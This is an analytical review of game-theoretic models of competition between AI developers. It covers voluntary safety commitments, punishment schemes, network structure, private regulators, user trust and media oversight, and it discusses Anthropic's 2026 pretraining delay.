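When punishing does little harm to the punisher, punishing every unsafe developer suppresses risk-taking even where taking risks would leave developers better off. In *Voluntary safety commitments*, published in *Technology in Society* in 2022, Han and colleagues propose punishing only developers that promised to be safe. Before a race starts, two developers may agree to play SAFE in every round. If both agree and one then plays UNSAFE, its partner or an institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to agree can take risks without penalty.

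The model covers short races between two developers and leaves out detection and the Conditionally Safe strategy. Committing lowers a developer's payoff by ε per round, because the developer gives up other options.

### The five strategies

| Strategy | Agrees to commit? | If both agree | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed safe | yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Committed punisher | yes | SAFE, and slows a partner that cheats | UNSAFE |
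| False committer | yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Uncommitted safe | no | – | SAFE |
| Open risk-taker | no | – | UNSAFE |

Committed developers play SAFE only with partners that have also committed. They play UNSAFE against everyone else, including an uncommitted safe developer, which then loses the race. Committed safe developers benefit when others punish those who break their commitments, but never give up any of their own payoff to punish them. When an institution punishes breaches instead, the model has no committed punishers.

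### Why the regulator need not know the risk

When a committed developer meets an open risk-taker, they have no agreement, so both play UNSAFE and earn the same. Two open risk-takers also both play UNSAFE. Committing therefore changes the outcome only when two committed developers meet and both play SAFE. Committed developers risk-dominate open risk-takers when

B/(2W) + π_SS − ε > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + π_UU)

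Apart from ε, this is the condition for mutual safety to be better for the group. At s = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.33, compared with 0.78 for Always Safe against Always Unsafe. Conditional restraint eliminates the gap between the two thresholds as long as nobody cheats. A commitment cost of 1 per round, equal to the cost of safety, raises the exact threshold only from 0.34 to 0.35.

The scheme can allow useful risk-taking without a regulator who knows s or p_r, because developers learn from experience which arrangement gives them a higher payoff. At p_r = 0.2, two open risk-takers earn more than two committed developers, so developers abandon agreements. At p_r = 0.6, the risk-takers earn less, and agreements spread.

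Commitments can also get started among unsafe developers. A lone committed developer matches their speed and earns as much as they do, whereas a lone Always Safe developer loses every race against them. Once there are two committed developers, they gain from meeting each other. At p_r = 0.6 and the paper's selection strength of 1, a lone committed developer takes over a population of open risk-takers about 26 per cent of the time.

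### When cheating pays

Voluntary commitments are vulnerable to false committers, which promise to develop safely but don't, and so benefit from their partner's restraint. Against a committed safe developer, a false committer earns what an Always Unsafe developer earns against an Always Safe one. When the probability of disaster is below about 0.67, breaking the commitment therefore earns more than keeping it, and commitments without penalties soon lose their value.

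Committed punishers beat false committers under the same conditions in which Punishers beat Always Unsafe developers. If the false committer still finishes first, the threshold disaster probability is close to 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_β), or 0.60 for s = 1.5 and s_β = 1. But if the punisher slows itself by only 0.3, it moves at 0.7 and the false committer at 0.5, so the punisher finishes first and committed punishers have the advantage at every disaster probability.

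An institution slows the cheat without slowing its partner, and if both partners cheat, it slows both. Han and colleagues specify that a cheat's speed falls from s to s − s_β. It follows that the honest partner wins whenever s_β is greater than s − 1, the speed gained by cheating. With a smaller penalty, committed safe developers have the advantage over false committers when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3(s − s_β))

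At s = 3, a penalty of 1 leaves the cheat twice as fast as its partner, and the threshold is 0.83, only slightly below the 0.89 without penalties. The regulator therefore needs some idea of s to set a penalty that works. It can set the penalty well above its estimate of what is needed, because a harsh penalty does not affect developers that openly take risks.

### Which strategy displaces which

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers at s = 1.5 to compare commitments against punishment of all unsafe work. The table gives the share of time in which the whole population is unsafe, calculated from their payoff formulas with no cost of committing. Cheap punishment means s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, and costly punishment means both are 1. Punishment by the institution also reduces speed by 1.

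| Who punishes | Whom they punish | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers, cheaply | all unsafe developers | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Peers, cheaply | only false committers | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Peers, at high cost | all unsafe developers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Peers, at high cost | only false committers | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Institution | all unsafe developers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Institution | only false committers | 100% | 0% | 0% |

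With commitments, risk-taking survives in the innovation zone (p_r = 0.2) even when punishing others barely lowers the punisher's own payoff or when an institution does the punishing. Developers who openly take risks displace both kinds of committed developer, and nobody is allowed to punish them. In a short summary of the work, *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, Han, Santos and colleagues show the same contrast between commitments and unconditional punishment across a range of speeds and risks.

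In the dilemma zone, results depend on how well punishment works. When punishers lose little by punishing, committed punishers displace both open risk-takers and false committers. Committed safe developers can still replace the punishers by chance, just as Always Safe developers replace Punishers. False committers then invade, but punishers soon drive them out.

When punishment is costly, a lone punisher cannot displace false committers. Committed developers can take over again only after the population drifts from false commitment to open risk-taking, which earns the same if committing is free. At p_r = 0.6, the population consists of false committers about 65 per cent of the time and committed punishers 33 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues also find that cheating occurs when punishment is inefficient, and suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as another penalty.

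A small payoff deduction for forming an agreement reduces unsafe behaviour in this case. Two false committers incur the deduction for an agreement that neither keeps, while open risk-takers avoid it, so the population moves out of false commitment faster. If both parties lose 0.1 per round whenever they form an agreement, the unsafe share at p_r = 0.6 falls from 67 to about 21 per cent.

In the compliance zone (p_r = 0.9), developers are safe under every scheme. Han and colleagues report that uncommitted safe developers are the most common type when risk is high. Based on payoffs, committed ones should be more common, since they earn about 33 per round in an evenly split population and uncommitted ones earn 26. At this selection strength, neither type could displace the other in any realistic time, so their shares mean little. Both types are safe among themselves.

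### What the scheme requires

In the model, each developer sees immediately whether its partner played UNSAFE in the last round. In practice, a breach may consist of tests that a laboratory never ran, and a rival may not discover this for months. Suppose punishment burdens the punisher only slightly, and a developer that cheats in a 100-step race goes undetected for 37 rounds, a little over half the time it would need to finish unpunished. By then it is far enough ahead to win despite the penalty.

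A penalty imposed after the race cannot slow a developer down, so it would have to take away part of the prize. That may be impossible if the winner dominates its field or is beyond the reach of the courts. Withholding the prize in advance is more promising. Han and colleagues note that vaccine developers must convince authorities that a product is safe before they can profit, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system at once. If AI systems needed approval before deployment and p_r were 0.4, the approval body would have to deny the prize to about 63 per cent of cheats to give committed safe developers the advantage. This figure follows from the short-race formula, in which losing the prize has the same effect as a disaster.

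The scheme also depends on committed developers playing UNSAFE against those who refuse to sign. If they played SAFE against everyone, open risk-takers would exploit them just as Always Unsafe developers exploit Always Safe ones, and the threshold would return to 0.78. In an appendix, Han and colleagues find similar levels of safety when committed developers who don't punish play SAFE without an agreement, but those who do punish still play UNSAFE against refusers.

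Carrying out this threat is risky because when one developer refuses, both cut corners, which could double the danger to the public. The problem grows with more competitors. Suppose the committed teams in a five-team race play SAFE only if all five have signed. The threshold against open risk-takers stays at 1 − 1/s, much better than the 0.94 that Always Safe teams need. But even if 90 per cent of developers are committed, only 59 per cent of races will have five signatories, and in the rest every committed team plays UNSAFE. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two teams to future work.

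The scheme also doesn't protect outsiders. If a disaster harms outsiders by the equivalent of about a third of the prize, mutual safety is better for everyone combined once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.20. But at 0.25, two developers who openly take risks still earn about 58 each, compared with 51 each for two committed developers, so developers leave the agreement. Letting developers refuse to commit works well only when they bear most of the harm themselves and have enough experience of earlier races to judge it. In a single race to general AI, they would have to guess, as a regulator would.

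Han and colleagues propose that developers join safety agreements voluntarily but then face binding penalties for breach, possibly imposed by an international institution, since competitors may be in different countries. They contrast this with soft law, meaning codes of conduct, private standards and other rules that governments do not directly enforce. They argue that ordinary contracts could enforce such agreements. Rivals in different countries would still have to accept the authority of the same court and allow inspections.

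### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a voluntary delay that lacks most of these features. It had postponed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company aimed to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", so there is no partner. The delay does have a condition based on Anthropic's own progress. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its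 safety and security by January. The announcement sets no penalty for resuming early, beyond any damage to the company's reputation. Outsiders may also struggle to check the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether it might be just a normal gap between training runs, although Amodei says that outside evaluators with access similar to employees' have begun working with the company.

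In the model's terms, Anthropic is closest to an uncommitted safe developer, whose restraint does not depend on what its rivals do. The essay passage that StanislavKrym quotes calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on the technology itself because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company substantially revised that policy in February 2026, arguing that the level of catastrophic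 risk depends on all frontier developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same pressure not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Lifland quotes Amodei as now proposing legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. That would provide an enforcer but would bind companies whether or not they had made a promise.

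## Races among connected and unequal developers

In the models so far, any developer may race any other, and all have the same basic speed. Real developers differ in how many rivals they have and how fast they can work. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022), Theodor Cimpeanu, Francisco Santos and colleagues studied differences in the number of rivals. They found that a few developers with many rivals can make safe work spread in short races where it would otherwise die out. Differences in speed have received less attention. The race model's payoffs suggest that a small lead makes safety harder to sustain, while a large one makes the leader work safely.

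### The networks

In a network model, each developer races only the developers it has links to, and copies only them. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared four arrangements.

| Network | Who races whom | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Everyone races everyone | 100 |
| Square lattice | Each developer races its four nearest neighbours on a grid whose opposite edges join up | 1,024 |
| Barabási–Albert | Developers join one at a time and pick two rivals, preferring those that already have many | 1,000 |
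| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin | Each newcomer picks an existing link at random and races the developers at both ends | 1,000 |

In the last two networks, which are scale-free, the share of developers with k links falls roughly as 1/k³. Most developers therefore have few links, and a handful, called hubs, have very many. The average is four links, as on the lattice. By the standard formula for such networks, half the developers have only two links, while the largest hub has 60 or more. The two networks differ mainly in clustering, since a developer's rivals in the second often race each other too.

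Each developer starts as Always Safe or Always Unsafe at random. Its payoff is its total earnings from all its races. At each step, one developer compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and uses the usual imitation formula to decide whether to copy it. The selection strength is 1, high enough that in short races developers practically always copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. The team ran each setting for 10,000 generations, 25 times on each of ten networks per scale-free type, and measured the final share of unsafe developers. There is no mutation, so the starting mix matters more than in the earlier models.

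### Results by zone

| Race | Square lattice | Scale-free, payoffs summed |
|---|---|---|
| Short, innovation zone | No real change | UNSAFE still common |
| Short, dilemma zone | Slightly more SAFE near the upper boundary | Much less UNSAFE at medium and high risk, little change at low risk |
| Short, compliance zone | No real change | SAFE still common |
| Long, UNSAFE better for the group | No real change | More UNSAFE |
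| Long, SAFE better for the group | No real change | Some UNSAFE just past the boundary |

The lattice results closely match the well-mixed ones, and giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four makes no difference, so limiting whom developers can interact with has little effect by itself. The results change when some developers have many more links than others, and they change more in the clustered network.

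In short races, scale-free networks shrink but do not eliminate the part of the dilemma zone that needs regulation, and Cimpeanu and colleagues still advise regulators to intervene there. In long races, they conclude that developers need little encouragement to take risks because useful risk-taking already survives in these networks, although some harmful risk-taking does too.

These results depend on adding up each developer's payoffs across its links. When payoffs were instead divided by the number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the lattice. In one region of the long race, they produced more unwanted UNSAFE play than the lattice or the well-mixed population.

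### Why hubs change what spreads

The payoffs below show why summing matters. They are what a developer in a short race earns per round from each rival when s = 1.5 and the disaster and detection probabilities are both 0.5.

| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Always Unsafe | 75.6 | 38.25 |

An unsafe developer with two links can earn at most 151 per round, while a safe hub with 60 links, half of them to safe rivals, earns about 1,580. The hub's small neighbours therefore copy it, although the unsafe ones do better than the hub in each separate race. As they turn safe, the hub's payoff rises to 3,060. An unsafe hub of the same size also converts its neighbours to unsafe development, but its payoff falls as a result, from about 3,400 when half its rivals are safe to about 2,300 when none are.

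Small developers can't outearn a hub, so a hub changes strategy only when it meets a richer hub. Once each hub's neighbours have copied its strategy, the safe hub earns 3,060 and the unsafe hub 2,300, so the unsafe hub copies the safe one. The outcome at that stage depends on whether a group of safe developers earns more than a group of unsafe ones, and the same comparison sets the group's threshold of 0.33.

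Earlier, when hubs still have mixed neighbours, the unsafe hub has the higher payoff. The risk-dominance test from the well-mixed model then applies, with its threshold of 0.78. The outcome depends on whether hubs meet before or after they have converted their neighbours, so the real threshold should lie between 0.33 and 0.78. This would explain why the simulations show more safety at medium and high risk in the dilemma zone but little improvement at low risk. The explanation follows from the payoffs, but the 2022 paper does not set it out in this form.

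The same reasoning applies to long races. At a detection probability of 0.6 and a disaster probability of 0.1, SAFE spreads in a well-mixed population although UNSAFE is better for the group. But an unsafe hub with 60 unsafe rivals earns about 69 per round, while a safe developer with two links earns at most about 4, so the hub's neighbours keep copying it. A safe hub of equal size with safe rivals earns only 60, so it would copy the unsafe hub too. A large hub can also sustain the strategy that is worse for the group. At a disaster probability of 0.3, where SAFE is better, an unsafe hub with 80 links still earns more than a safe one with 60.

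The mechanism disappears when payoffs are averaged, because a safe hub then scores at most 51, while an unsafe neighbour that races only safe developers scores 75.6. The hub therefore has a reason to copy the neighbour, rather than the other way round.

### Making a few hubs permanently safe

If everyone copies the hubs, or best-connected developers, a regulator might need to control only the hubs. To test this, Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers always choose safe development, whatever their neighbours earned. They started with the best-connected developer and added the next best-connected until they had covered the top tenth.

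| Race | Disaster probability | Detection probability | Better for the group | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.5 | SAFE | UNSAFE fell sharply as the hubs became safe, then levelled off |
| Short | 0.1 | 0.5 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE fell gradually |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.6 | SAFE | One safe developer, the largest hub, made everyone safe in most runs |
| Long | 0.1 | 0.6 | UNSAFE | The same single hub usually made everyone safe |

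The paper counts a developer as a hub if it has at least a third as many links as the best-connected one. About ten developers in 1,000 meet this threshold in a network of this kind, so a very small group accounts for most of the gain in the short race. Making moderately connected developers permanently safe first, and the largest hubs last, eliminated the sharp early gain. In a well-mixed population, making a tenth of all developers permanently safe had very little effect on the others.

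In a long race, a single safe hub is enough for others to start copying it, because it earns well even when its rivals are unsafe. With a detection probability of 0.6, a safe developer earns 2.04 per round against an unsafe rival, more than it earns against a safe one. In a short race, a safe hub surrounded by unsafe rivals loses every prize. With 60 such rivals it earns 108 per round, and an unsafe neighbour with two links may earn slightly more, about 114, so the hub needs some safe rivals before others will copy it.

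Subsidising safe hubs brought only slight improvements, even when the subsidy was very large. In the paper's supplement, the team made a random tenth of the hubs permanently safe and then raised their payoffs. One version added 200 per round, the value of winning a prize at twice the normal speed. The other added ten million, so that any neighbour that compared itself with them would copy them. A likely reason for the small effect is that a small developer that copies a subsidised hub gets none of the subsidy. It still loses its other races to unsafe rivals, and it may soon copy one of them.

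The unwanted effect is clearest in the last row of the table, where one safe hub ends risk-taking that would have made developers better off, and their income falls by about 13 per cent. In the short race at low risk, each pair of developers that switches to SAFE loses more, about 26 per cent, but fewer switch. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore consider targeting hubs a fairly robust policy for short races when the risk is unknown, and a poor one for long races where risk-taking is useful. These losses include only developers' income.

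The policy is also costly for the hub. If all 60 of its rivals are unsafe, the earnings of a hub that must switch to SAFE in the short race fall from about 2,300 to 108 per round, and they recover only if its neighbours follow. A company would resist such a rule, and its shareholders might not wait for earnings to recover. A large hub that never gave up unsafe work could also keep its neighbours unsafe.

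### Many links, more money or greater speed

The 2022 paper describes its networks as reflecting inequality among firms and nations, but a hub differs from other developers only in taking part in more races. In each race, it is no faster than its smallest rival would be with the same precautions. A hub in 60 races is rich because it can win 60 prizes at once, and it never has to divide its staff or computing power among the races.

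That suits a large company with separate, well-funded teams in many markets. It suits a laboratory with one main model and a limited supply of chips much less well, since each extra race would slow down the others. The averaged version, which Cimpeanu and colleagues interpret as a cost of maintaining links, is closer to the laboratory's situation, and in that version the benefit of the network disappears.

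The main open question about these results is therefore whether firms copy total or average success. Small firms do look to large ones for standards, methods and managers. But a firm deciding how much to test its only product would learn more from how testing affected profit on one product than from a large firm's total profits.

### When a stronger developer can afford to be safe

Han and colleagues raised the question of unequal speed in their 2019 agenda. They expected stronger teams to spend more on safety to be sure of keeping the prize, and weaker teams to spend less on it to catch up. None of the evolutionary models described so far tests this prediction, but their short-race payoffs can be extended to do so.

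Suppose the stronger developer works v times as fast as the weaker one when both take the same precautions. With s = 1.5 and no detection, the results depend on whether v is larger than s.

| Stronger developer's speed (v) | Stronger developer prefers SAFE to UNSAFE | Both playing SAFE is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | above 0.67, if the rival is safe | above 0.67 |
| 1.2 | above 0.34, if the rival is safe | only above 0.99 |
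| 2 | above 0.34, whatever the rival does | above 0.81 |

At v = 2, the stronger developer wins even if it plays SAFE and its rival plays UNSAFE. Playing UNSAFE would only bring the prize sooner, at the risk of losing it. The stronger developer therefore plays SAFE at almost exactly the disaster probabilities where safety is best for the pair. If it cares about its total payoff rather than its payoff per round, it plays SAFE at nearly any positive risk. This is the case Han and colleagues had in mind. The weaker developer has no chance of the prize, but it still saves the safety cost and gains market share by playing UNSAFE, so it plays UNSAFE up to a disaster probability of about 0.81.

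A lead of 20 per cent has the opposite effect. If both developers are safe, the weaker one is certain to lose, so it risks nothing by cutting corners and can win that way. The stronger developer must then do the same to stay ahead. Two equal developers could sustain mutual safety when the risk is above 0.67, but these two can't at any realistic level of risk.

Certainty about who wins exaggerates this result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a model of two rational players, the stronger side only has better odds. The model keeps a frontrunner's lead in capability separate from the speed it gains by racing, and racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, f. Putting this rule into the short race and counting total payoffs, a developer whose chance of winning is w when both are safe will stay safe beside a safe rival if

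p_r ≥ (1 − w) × (1 − 1/f)

With f = 2.72, two equal developers both stay safe above 0.32. If the chances are 70 and 30 per cent, the stronger one stays safe above 0.19 and the weaker one only above 0.44. Inequality still makes mutual safety harder, because the weaker developer has less to lose and must also choose to stay safe, but the effect is now gradual.

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment started with equal speeds, so one could lead only through earlier choices in the race. Falling behind still led them to play unsafely. A leader may also be unsure of its position, because rivals can hide progress. Fudenberg and Koh model a delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible to its rival, and find that a longer delay makes it more tempting to break an arrangement to slow down.

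In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the same model implies that extra resources for all developers, as opposed to a lead for one, can improve safety when there are few competitors, since firms then have enough to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

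### Unequal beliefs about risk

Developers may also disagree about the danger. Han and colleagues listed risk perception among the questions for their programme and expected teams that underestimate the risk to skip safety more often. Such beliefs have no effect in the race models, because developers copy strategies based on actual average payoffs, including losses from disasters. If the true disaster probability is 0.9, UNSAFE dies out in a population that starts evenly mixed, even if every developer believes it is 0.3, provided that they see enough disasters to learn from.

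Developers in a single race cannot learn from earlier ones, so their choices depend on their beliefs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rational competitors racing to build general AI and calls one result the Saviour's Trap. Competitors differ in how safe they think each one's system would be, and a competitor that trusts its own system more than its rival's sees an extra benefit in finishing first. The paper suggests that real differences in safety research could produce the same trap without anyone being mistaken. A developer's confidence in its own precautions could then speed up the race.

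### What the network means when there are few developers

Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like. As evidence that some developers have many more connections than others, they cite collaboration among firms and co-authorship among scientists. Collaborating is different from racing, though, and two companies may compete fiercely without ever working together. The model also uses the same links for racing and copying, although a start-up can copy a famous laboratory that is unaware of it.

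With a handful of frontier developers, the shape of the network matters more than its size. Suppose there are five developers, only one of them unsafe, with a disaster probability of 0.5 and the short-race payoffs above. If a safe developer at the centre races each of the other four, and those four race nobody else, the central developer earns 154.8 and the unsafe one earns 75.6, so the unsafe developer copies the central one and becomes safe. If all five race one another, the unsafe developer earns 302.4 and each safe one earns 154.8, so unsafe work spreads.

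Leading laboratories that build general-purpose models for the same customers are much closer to the second case. They have no hub, so the well-mixed model, with the small-population effects described earlier, fits them better. The network results are a better fit for the wider industry, where large companies compete in many markets and most firms in only one or two. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest making connections in that setting more varied as a way out of the race. In their model, this would also make the outcome depend more on the strategy the largest companies happened to start with.

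## Regulators, users and the media as players

In the models described so far, the people watching the race do not change their behavior in response to it. Unsafe work is detected with a fixed probability, and institutions punish breaches whatever the expense. In reality, these groups have their own budgets and interests, so regulators can skimp on inspections, users can stop checking, and journalists can publish guesses. Since 2023, a group of related models has let regulators, users and commentators copy the strategies with the highest payoffs, as developers do.

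### Paying private regulators

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) add regulators to the short race and study regulatory markets, a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Under this proposal, the government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire a private regulator to show that they meet the targets. The journal version (Bova, 2024) applies the same model to auditors.

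The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators. A high-quality regulator spends more on tools and staff, so it loses 1 per company, and it catches unsafe work with probability 0.6. A low-quality regulator breaks even and catches nobody. Companies know which kind of regulator they face before they act, and their strategy can be Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one, so the company has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

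A company that is detected can therefore lose the prize, whereas in the original race it lost only a round's income. The next table gives payoffs per round at s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, with a prize worth 100 per round and no market income. The published formula for an unsafe company with a safe rival appears to be missing the factor s, which the table includes.

| Company and rival | Low-quality regulator | High-quality regulator |
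|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 30 | 25 |

Whatever its rival does, a company does better playing UNSAFE under a low-quality regulator and SAFE under a high-quality one. With the high-quality regulator, the disaster probability above which SAFE spreads falls from 0.79 to 0.43, close to the 0.33 above which companies do better if they all play SAFE. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 brings these two thresholds closest together. A much higher rate would also deter risk-taking that benefits the companies.

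Getting regulators to invest in quality is difficult. The table below compares three ways for the government to pay them, each with a payment of 1.2. Each cell lists the profit of a high-quality regulator, then that of a low-quality one.

| Companies' behaviour | Flat payment | Payment per unsafe company caught | Payment withdrawn if an unsafe company slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
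| Always Unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

A flat payment fails because a low-quality regulator gets the same money as a high-quality one and has lower costs. Paying regulators only for each unsafe company they catch also fails, though it looks more efficient. Companies behave safely in front of a high-quality regulator, which then catches nobody and cannot cover its costs. A bigger bounty does not solve this. At 3 per catch, a high-quality regulator would earn 0.8 while companies stayed unsafe, but it would fall back to −1 once they responded to it. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. Bova and colleagues compare such complacent regulators to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

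In the model, regulation works when every regulator is paid and any that lets an unsafe company through has to return the money. A high-quality regulator then keeps its pay when deterrence succeeds. The payment only has to exceed 1, the difference in profit between low-quality and high-quality regulators. The result is not fully stable, because companies can drift into being safe unconditionally. A low-quality regulator then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so regulators cut corners and unsafe work can return.

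The scheme also depends on the government discovering what regulators missed, which the model assumes it always does. If the government discovers only a fraction m of the misses, a careless regulator keeps its pay the rest of the time, and the payoffs imply that the payment must exceed 1/m. The payment must be more than 2 if half the misses are discovered and more than 10 if a tenth are. Bova accepts that the government must monitor AI incidents itself. This division of labour is reasonable for ordinary products, because failures show up in use and the government can act on them later. It is less suited to a system whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe, because taking back the regulator's pay afterward would achieve little.

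In the model, a government inspector eliminates unsafe work throughout the dilemma zone, while a market of private regulators with the same detection rate does not. But the inspector also keeps punishing companies in the innovation zone, where private regulators mostly give up because they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count this in the market's favour. They use the example of large language models with a disaster probability of around 50 per cent and a speed advantage of around 4, which would fall mostly in the innovation zone. That conclusion leaves out harm to the public. By the correction for outside losses derived earlier, the same case moves into the dilemma zone if a disaster's harm to outsiders exceeds a quarter of the prize. Bova and colleagues also find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough.

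Something like a regulatory market now exists in law. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed an AI law with a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five private verifiers, as LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. LawAI objects that developers typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such frameworks. In the model's terms, this is worse than a flat payment, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one.

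### Why users must be able to tell good regulators from bad

Users can also discipline regulators by refusing to adopt AI that a bad regulator has approved. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with three populations. In each game, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules.

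The following payoffs apply when the user adopts the system. The developer receives 4 in sales, and the regulator receives 4 in funding. The user receives 4 if the system is safe and 4ε if it is not, where ε is negative for a system that does more harm than good. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. If an enforcing regulator meets an unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator pays another 0.5 to punish it.

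| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

The regulator gets a higher payoff by doing nothing, whatever the developer does. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and developers stop building safe systems. Users still adopt the unsafe systems if ε is positive and reject them if it is negative. A harsher penalty for developers would not change this outcome, because no regulator would impose it.

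Alalawi and colleagues first try a bonus for catching unsafe developers. If the bonus exceeds 1, enough to cover both the enforcement and the punishment, regulators start to enforce and developers become safe. With no one left to catch, regulators earn no bonuses and stop enforcing, and unsafe work returns. The regulatory market has the same weakness, but the bonus does somewhat better here because developers cannot see a regulator's effort before they act, so regulators sometimes catch them. The bonus produces a mixture of safe and unsafe periods when unsafe AI is still worth using, and no lasting adoption when unsafe AI is harmful.

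The second remedy is to let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if that reputation is good. A lax regulator now loses its funding of 4, while a conscientious one keeps 3.5 after costs. Unlike the bonus, this reward remains when every developer is safe. Among safe developers, a regulator does better by enforcing once more than an eighth of users adopt in this way, even if all other users refuse AI. A developer gains from being safe if it meets both an adopting user and an enforcing regulator in more than a third of its games. In the simulations, users who consider reputation bring about adoption, enforcement and safety together, whatever the size of the bonus and whether or not unsafe AI is harmful.

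If users cannot tell regulators apart, a regulator gets its reward of 4 whether or not it enforces safety rules, so it has no reason to enforce them. Even if users can tell them apart, enforcement may be too expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator would lose money even if every user rewarded it, and Alalawi and colleagues find that safety then fails to take hold. They consider high costs plausible for the most advanced systems, since evaluators need computing power and staff that AI companies also want. They recommend public investment in testing and subsidies for promising evaluators.

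### When checking has a price

In that model, users can check developers' reputations without reducing their own payoffs, but they must either follow those reputations or refuse AI altogether. They can't adopt AI regardless of reputation and rely on others to be careful. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds this option in a game where users deal with the same developer repeatedly and lose some payoff each time they check its behaviour. The paper defines trust as checking less often.

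Some users in the model always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Others follow tit-for-tat: they adopt at first, check every round, and stop adopting if the developer was unsafe. More trusting users check until the developer has been safe several times in a row, then check only occasionally. Over ten rounds, a user who needs three safe rounds and then checks a tenth of the time does 37 per cent as much checking as a tit-for-tat user. The fifth type stops adopting after repeated unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally.

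Users who check can keep developers safe without any fine. Suppose adoption brings a developer 4 per round, safety costs 0.5, and the relationship lasts ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer earns 4 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.4 from a user who checks, because that user buys only once. UNSAFE therefore earns more than SAFE once more than about 86 per cent of users have stopped checking. Users have a reason to stop when the market is safe, because checking then costs them money without benefiting them.

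If the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety, even developers whom users trust blindly do better by being safe. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that most people adopt, and safe systems that most people adopt. The third requires both a sufficient penalty and checks that users can afford at least occasionally. Checking probably matters most at the beginning, because a safe developer without customers only loses the cost of safety, and cautious users can reward it for being safe. The model assumes that an institution always imposes the penalty, so it does not address why a regulator would bother to do so.

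### Can the media do the regulator's job?

Most users cannot inspect an AI system or its regulator, so they depend on what others report. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore add a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator either pays to investigate, and then always gives correct advice, or guesses and is wrong with probability p_w. Correct advice earns a reputational reward b_I, and wrong advice costs c_w. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

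p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I

where c_I is the cost of an investigation. With guesses wrong half the time and a reputational cost of 1, any positive reward is enough when an investigation costs 0.5. When it costs 5, the reward must exceed 9.

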